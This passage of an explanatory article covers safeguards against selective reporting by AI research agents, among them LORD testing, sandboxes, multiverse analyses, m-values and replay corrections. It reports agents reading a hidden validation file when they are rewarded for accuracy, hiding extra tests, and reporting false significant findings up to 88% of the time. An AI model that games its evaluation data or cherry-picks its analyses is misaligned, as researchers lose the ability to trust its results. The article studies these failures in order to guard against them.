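| 2 | Yes | 0.0008 | 0.00163 | Yes |
| 3 | No | 1.00 | 0.00188 | No |
| 4 | Yes | 0.00005 | 0.00074 | Yes |
| 5 | No | 1.00 | 0.00197 | No |

The first four weights are 0.0535, 0.0116, 0.0099 and 0.0082. The first threshold is 0.025 × 0.0535 = 0.00134. The second is 0.00163, the sum of 0.025 × 0.0116 from the starting budget and 0.025 × 0.0535 from the first test's discovery. The fourth is lower, at 0.025 × (0.0082 + 0.0099 + 0.0116) = 0.00074, because the third test produced no discovery and the most recent one was two tests earlier. If none of the first four tests had produced a discovery, the fifth threshold would have been 0.00017.

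LORD is a poor choice for a short list of tests. A Bonferroni correction for five tests has a threshold of 0.01, looser than every threshold in the table. Even for Kucharski's 25 tests, the Bonferroni threshold would be 0.002. LORD is more useful for a long list. Sargsyan simulated 2,000 hypotheses, of which 200 were true. Testing each at the 5% level found about 128 real effects and 90 false ones, so 41% of the reported effects were false. With LORD, only 1.1% of the reported effects were false, but it found only about 58 of the real ones.

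Under the same assumptions, a Bonferroni correction would find about 41 real effects, and the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure about 79. An agent that can wait until it has finished all its tests should therefore not use LORD. LORD suits an agent that must act on each result before choosing the next hypothesis.

### Enforcing the budget

An agent can bypass a statistical rule that exists only in its instructions, so Sargsyan built the rule into the software around the agent. A single function determines the verdict on each hypothesis. It calculates the threshold from the record of past tests, compares the p-value with that threshold and updates the budget. The program offers no way to compare a p-value with 0.05 instead. A fixed template chooses the statistical test, loads the data and passes the agent's code only the data meant for exploration.

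LORD's guarantee assumes that the p-value of a false hypothesis is independent of the other results, and reusing the same data can break this assumption. The template therefore tests each hypothesis on its own slice of the validation data, which makes the estimates less precise. With 25 hypotheses, each estimate uses a twenty-fifth of the data, so its standard error is five times as large as it would be with all the data.

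Code that runs on the same computer could still open the validation file directly. Sargsyan also built a *sandbox*, a restricted environment without that file, and tested it with code written by Claude Sonnet 4.6. One prompt rewarded the model only for validation accuracy and told it to load any validation data it could find. All the working programs written under this prompt read the file when run outside the sandbox, but none could read it inside. Under an ordinary prompt, none of 100 programs tried to read the file, even though the prompt gave its location.

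The test shows that the barrier works, but not how often an agent would look without encouragement. It also covers only the sandbox, which the released system does not yet use, relying instead on the template. No sandbox can hide a public dataset that the agent can get from a software library or remember from training.

### How the three methods compare

| Method | What it assumes | Search it blocks | What can still go wrong |
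|---|---|---|---|
| Lock Before Reveal | Known randomisation, a fixed outcome and hidden batches | Choosing adjustment variables for the result they give | The team stops when the result looks good |
| Preregistering for the next model | A language model produces part of the data | Trying prompts and models until one gives the desired result | The new model makes systematic labelling errors |
| LORD with separate validation data | Valid, independent p-values | Testing many hypotheses and reporting every p-value below 0.05 | The agent compares its idea with an unfairly weak alternative |

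None of these safeguards corrects a wrong method. Sargsyan tested five changes to a wine classifier with a common test that treats 30 overlapping samples as independent. Three changes got p-values below 0.0001 and passed LORD's thresholds. A valid test on separate data gave p-values from 0.125 to 1, and none of the changes passed. The valid test used few wines and may have missed real improvements, since one of the changes is known to help on these data. But when Sargsyan ran both tests on simulated models that were equally good, the common test gave a false positive 37% of the time and the valid one 4.9%. Lock Before Reveal has a similar weakness if the program treats repeated measurements of one person as independent.

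All three methods also fail if someone sees the outcomes early and nobody records it. An agent that can open a later batch can choose adjustment variables to suit that batch's outcomes. A researcher with early access to an unreleased model can tune the prompt on it before registering. An agent that runs 20 tests on the validation file but submits only the smallest p-value has one test counted against its budget instead of 20. Access controls therefore matter as much as the statistics, because honest record-keeping cannot be assumed.

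A result can pass all of these safeguards and still be fragile, because an analysis the agent fixed in advance may depend on a few unusual rows.

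## Safeguards that compare a result with the analyses not reported

Researchers can tell that an effect is fragile only by analysing the same data in other ways. Agents have made this easy, so researchers now use them to run alternatives to a reported analysis.

In a *multiverse analysis*, the analyst lists the defensible options for each choice, runs every combination and reports all the results. Steegen and colleagues proposed this in *Increasing Transparency* (2016) because researchers often pick one way of processing their data arbitrarily and then present it as the only analysis they would have done. A *specification curve* is a chart of the same results, with the estimates sorted from lowest to highest and the choices behind each marked underneath.

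Suppose an agent reports that having one student fewer per class raises test scores by 2.4 points. The file offers two outcomes, two ways to treat small districts, and the option of controlling for district income, which gives eight specifications. If each estimate has a standard error of 0.6, the sorted results might look like this:

| Estimate | 95% interval | Outcome | Small districts | Income control |
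|---|---|---|---|---|
| -0.3 | -1.5 to 0.9 | Reading | Dropped | Yes |
| 0.1 | -1.1 to 1.3 | Reading | Kept | Yes |
| 0.4 | -0.8 to 1.6 | Maths | Dropped | Yes |
| 0.7 | -0.5 to 1.9 | Maths | Kept | Yes |
| 1.6 | 0.4 to 2.8 | Reading | Dropped | No |
| 1.9 | 0.7 to 3.1 | Reading | Kept | No |
| 2.1 | 0.9 to 3.3 | Maths | Dropped | No |
| 2.4 | 1.2 to 3.6 | Maths | Kept | No |

The agent reported the most favourable row. The choice of outcome and the handling of small districts make little difference, but the effect is not significant in any row that controls for income.

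Half of the specifications are significant, but this does not mean the effect has a 50% chance of being real. District income may confound all four significant specifications. The share that is significant also depends on how the analyst divides up the options. Adding a second measure of income would give 12 specifications, and the share could fall to a third with no change in the evidence.

### The m-value

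Miao, Pritchard and Zou, who gave agents opposing beliefs about immigration and other topics, proposed a number that measures how unusual a reported result is among the alternatives. A p-value holds the analysis fixed and asks how often other samples would give a result at least as extreme. Their *m-value*, short for multiverse value, holds the data fixed and asks how often other analyses would. If t is the reported result and T is the result of an analysis drawn from a comparison set, then:

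m = 2 × the smaller of Pr(T ≤ t) and Pr(T ≥ t)

Suppose 20 other analyses of a dataset give these z-scores (estimates divided by their standard errors):

-4.0, -3.3, -2.9, -2.5, -2.2, -1.9, -1.7, -1.4, -1.2, -1.0, -0.8, -0.6, -0.4, -0.2, 0.1, 0.3, 0.6, 0.9, 1.4, 2.6

One agent reports a z-score of 2.3 and another reports -2.3, so both have a p-value of 0.021. Only one of the 20 analyses has a z-score at or above 2.3, so the first agent's m-value is 2 × 1/20 = 0.10. Four are at or below -2.3, so the second agent's m-value is 2 × 4/20 = 0.40. The positive result is therefore more unusual among these analyses. With 20 analyses, the smallest m-value above 0 is 0.10, so a cutoff of 0.05 requires a larger set.

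A small m-value does not always mean that the conclusion is fragile. If all 20 z-scores lay between 5 and 9, a reported z-score of 9.5 would have an m-value of 0, even though every analysis found a strong effect in the same direction. A more cautious report of 4.5 would also have an m-value of 0.

### How agents build the comparison set

Human researchers rarely record the analyses they abandon, so Miao, Pritchard and Zou use agents to generate a comparison set of analyses, a method they call *Agentic Bootstrap*. A language model writes descriptions of researchers with opposing beliefs and of one neutral researcher. Several agents work from each description, and the system logs every specification they fit, including those they would not have reported. Other agents then revise and review the specifications, and the specifications that pass review form the comparison set.

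Sixty agents tested whether immigration affects support for welfare, at a total cost of about $100 ($1.68 each). They produced about 6,000 specifications, of which 4,392 passed review. The middle 95% of the estimated changes in welfare support per one-point rise in the immigrant share spanned 4.0 percentage points. That is about 2.8 times the width of the average confidence interval from a single analysis, which was 1.4 points.

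That ratio probably overstates how much ordinary analysts would differ, because the agents were prompted to vary their choices systematically and not to settle on one method early. The set also mixes estimates based on the stock of immigrants with estimates based on the yearly flow. A change of one percentage point is much larger for a yearly flow than for a stock, so some of the spread may come from the units.

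The researchers then calculated m-values for 897 results reported by 42 human teams, using z-scores, which do not depend on the units. The middle 95% of the agents' z-scores ran from -5.3 to 2.9. Of the human results, 13.5% fell outside this range, compared with the 5% expected if the teams had drawn their analyses at random from the agents' set. Among statistically significant results, 40% of the human teams' and 16.7% of the agents' fell outside the range. Miao, Pritchard and Zou consider this consistent with substantial selective reporting by the human teams.

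### Whether the agents' set is a fair reference

We can infer selective reporting only if the agents' set represents what an unbiased researcher might have reported, but the human and agent results also differed in other ways. Agents checked the standard errors in the agents' set and repaired them where necessary, but nobody did this for the human results. A team whose method understates the standard error will report an extreme z-score even if it ran only one analysis. One human result, for example, had a z-score of -12.2 and an m-value of 0.03.

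The published percentages are consistent with this explanation. Every result outside the agents' range is statistically significant, which implies that about 34% of the human results were significant, compared with about 30% of the agents'. The gap would probably be larger if the teams had selected results for significance. The main difference is that the significant human results were more extreme, which could be because the teams selected the largest effects or because their standard errors were too small.

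The agents' set also has gaps, since about a fifth of the human specifications used a type of model that no agent had used. The prompts listed seven kinds of choice to vary, and Balaji and colleagues noted that such fixed lists can miss small decisions that change a conclusion. A comparison set built from the 150 agents that Gao and Xiao ran on market data would lack the most common human method, averaging relative changes, which 58% of the human finance teams used and no agent did.

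The comparison also depends on which personas the agents are given. Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026), in *Inference After Coding Agents*, pointed out that adding an extremely anti-immigration persona could make a strongly negative result look typical without any change to the data or the reported analysis. They also wrote that the latest models appear to be hard to steer with personas. If so, researchers will need another way to make the agents' analyses vary.

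Miao, Pritchard and Zou accept that an m-value depends on the comparison set, and recommend that researchers fix and report the models, personas and prompts. They also rebuilt the set with GPT-5.4 in Codex instead of Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code. The two sets ranked the human results similarly (rank correlation 0.93) and agreed on whether the m-value was below 0.05 in 93% of cases. This agreement is higher than the 77% expected by chance if each set flagged 13.5% of results. But it mainly shows that changing the analyst model made little difference. The two sets were not fully independent, because GPT-5.4 had also reviewed the first, and different personas or instructions might have changed the results from both.

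Even a perfect comparison set would show only whether a result is typical, and a typical result can be wrong. The Yes and Overlap checks have the same weakness. Gao and Xiao used agents to reanalyse ten published papers. In one, 91 of 192 specifications supported the published effect, but 90 of those 91 failed a *placebo test* because they also showed an "effect" before the event that was supposed to cause it.

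Conversely, an unusual result can be the right one. Suppose 50 agents analyse a survey that codes missing incomes as 99,999, and only one notices the code. Its result is the only correct one, but if it is also the lowest of the 50, its m-value is 0.04.

### Replaying the agent on other samples

Gunsilius and colleagues proposed a different correction, which keeps the prompt fixed and varies the data. After an agent has reported an analysis, their software draws many random subsamples, reruns the agent's code on each and sorts the subsamples by p-value. New agents then analyse some of the subsamples from scratch. If they choose the original agent's analysis more often on subsamples where it gives a small p-value, the original agent probably also chose it based on its result.

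Let p be the reported p-value, a the share of fresh agents that choose the same analysis on subsamples where its p-value is p or lower, and b the share that choose it on the others. Then:

corrected p-value = pa / (pa + (1 - p)b)

Suppose an agent reports a p-value of 0.03, and fresh agents choose its analysis on 60% of the favourable subsamples and 20% of the others. The corrected p-value is 0.018 / (0.018 + 0.194) = 0.085, which is no longer significant. If the fresh agents had chosen the analysis equally often on both kinds of subsample, the p-value would have stayed at 0.03.

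The agents analysed simulated trials of an employment programme that had no effect on any of nine outcomes, each measured twice. When asked for a "compelling, defensible finding", Claude Opus 5.5 reported a significant result 54% of the time and GPT-6.1 Sol 88%. Testing 18 independent outcomes at the 5% level would produce at least one false positive 60% of the time. The agents sometimes corrected for multiple testing, but this did not solve the problem because they chose which analyses to count after seeing the data. In simulations, the replay correction brought the false-positive rate close to 5%.

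The method needs at least 240 replays for each simulated dataset, and it works only if agents choose the same analysis often enough to measure its frequency. A request to "find me something interesting" may lead to a different analysis every time. The method also cannot account for a user who sees a result and asks for another attempt. It corrects only for selection, so a confounded regression that every agent chooses on every subsample keeps its small p-value.

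### Good specifications among poor ones

A multiverse analysis can also make a sound result look weak. Del Giudice and Gangestad (2021), in *A Traveler's Guide to the Multiverse*, objected that proponents had given little guidance on when options are arbitrary and when one is better than another. If the options are not equally good, running every combination can hide the good analyses among poor ones. Suppose three choices each have one sound option and two poor ones. Only one of the 27 combinations is sound throughout, and a real effect that appears only there will look like a fluke.

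Gao and Xiao tried to prevent this by separating the agents' tasks. One agent lists the analysis options for a published paper, and a second rates each as valid, questionable or invalid before anyone has seen an estimate. A third runs the combinations of options, and a fourth checks the code. For the ten papers, the second agent rejected 281 of 1,857 options as invalid and rated another 624 questionable. The median cost was $56 per paper.

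Screening helps, but the disagreement shifts to which options are valid. When GPT-5.6 Sol repeated the whole process, it gave the same rating to 66% of the options that both models had listed and reached the same overall verdict on six of the ten papers. For one paper, 10% of the original specifications supported the published claim, compared with 46% of GPT-5.6 Sol's. The original specifications all controlled for a difference in trends between the groups, a control that GPT-5.6 Sol never proposed. For another paper, the choice of significance test changed the share of supporting specifications from 0% to 38%.

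Anyone who wants a claim to look robust can therefore pick the analysis options that favour it. *Agentic Path Maps* (2026) describes a simpler abuse, in which researchers have AI generate a multiverse of analyses and report only the result they like. Bertran and colleagues want researchers to publish the range of results from an AI-generated analysis together with all the prompts, which would make both kinds of selection easier to spot.

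### Reanalysing published claims

Researchers have begun to apply these methods to published work on a large scale. In *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences using large language models*, Holtdirk, Marcolongo and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.7 the paper, the data and one claim from each of 180 studies. The model produced a usable effect size for 169 of them. It reached the original conclusion in 80% of these, but its effect size was within 0.05 standard deviations of the published one in only 24%. GPT-5.5 and the open-weight model GLM-5.1 reached the original conclusion about as often.

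Human analysts had already reanalysed 84 of the studies. Opus 4.7 produced a usable effect size for 82 of these, and on those it reached the original conclusion 95% of the time, compared with 83% for the human analysts. This does not show that the model was more accurate, because the claims were all findings that the original studies had reported, and a model that always answered "supported" would have scored close to 100%. The model's effect sizes also correlated more strongly with the published ones (0.46) than with those from the human reanalyses (0.11). The model may have followed the published analysis more closely, whereas the human analysts were free to choose their own. If the original researchers had obtained a false positive by selecting a favourable specification, a model that followed their analysis would reproduce it.

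A full multiverse analysis is a harder test. *An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research* (Gao and Xiao, 2026) used agents running Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 to reanalyse 324 finance papers in 62,409 specifications. The agents reproduced 42% of the main estimates. On average, 68% of a paper's specifications gave an estimate with the same sign as the published one, but only 25% had both that sign and a p-value below 0.10.

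These figures do not mean that three-quarters of the findings are false. Some of the failures are probably the agents' own, because they found the original data or code for only 20 papers and had to rebuild the data for the rest. Among claims they could reproduce, the 25% rises to 41%. Real effects can also fail such tests. If an effect exists and every specification is valid but has only a 50% chance of detecting it, on average half of them will miss it. Gao and Xiao warned that no study is likely to survive every defensible specification, and that if referees demand this, authors may report only the checks their results pass.

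The computer scientist Jessica Hullman (2026) raised a similar concern in *Living the metascience dream (or nightmare) with AI for science*, after asking Claude Code to reproduce one of her papers and build a multiverse analysis around it. The agent worked quickly, but it summarised the multiverse by the share of specifications that were significant. Hullman objected that this share has no clear meaning, because specifications are not random draws from a population. The objection also applies to the m-value, which treats analyses as draws from a distribution. Declaring the distribution makes that assumption visible but does not justify it.

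A multiverse avoids this problem when nearly all the analyses agree, because the conclusion then does not depend on how anyone weights them. Hullman's earlier post, *What a multiverse good for anyway?* (2026), gives the example of research in which birth order did not predict personality however the researchers analysed the data.

Hullman expects easy-to-run AI checks to lower acceptance rates at first by finding errors that human reviewers missed. Authors would then run the same checks throughout their work, and fragile findings would become harder to publish. But she fears that journals will favour safe, incremental results over riskier ideas, because robustness is easier to test than importance.
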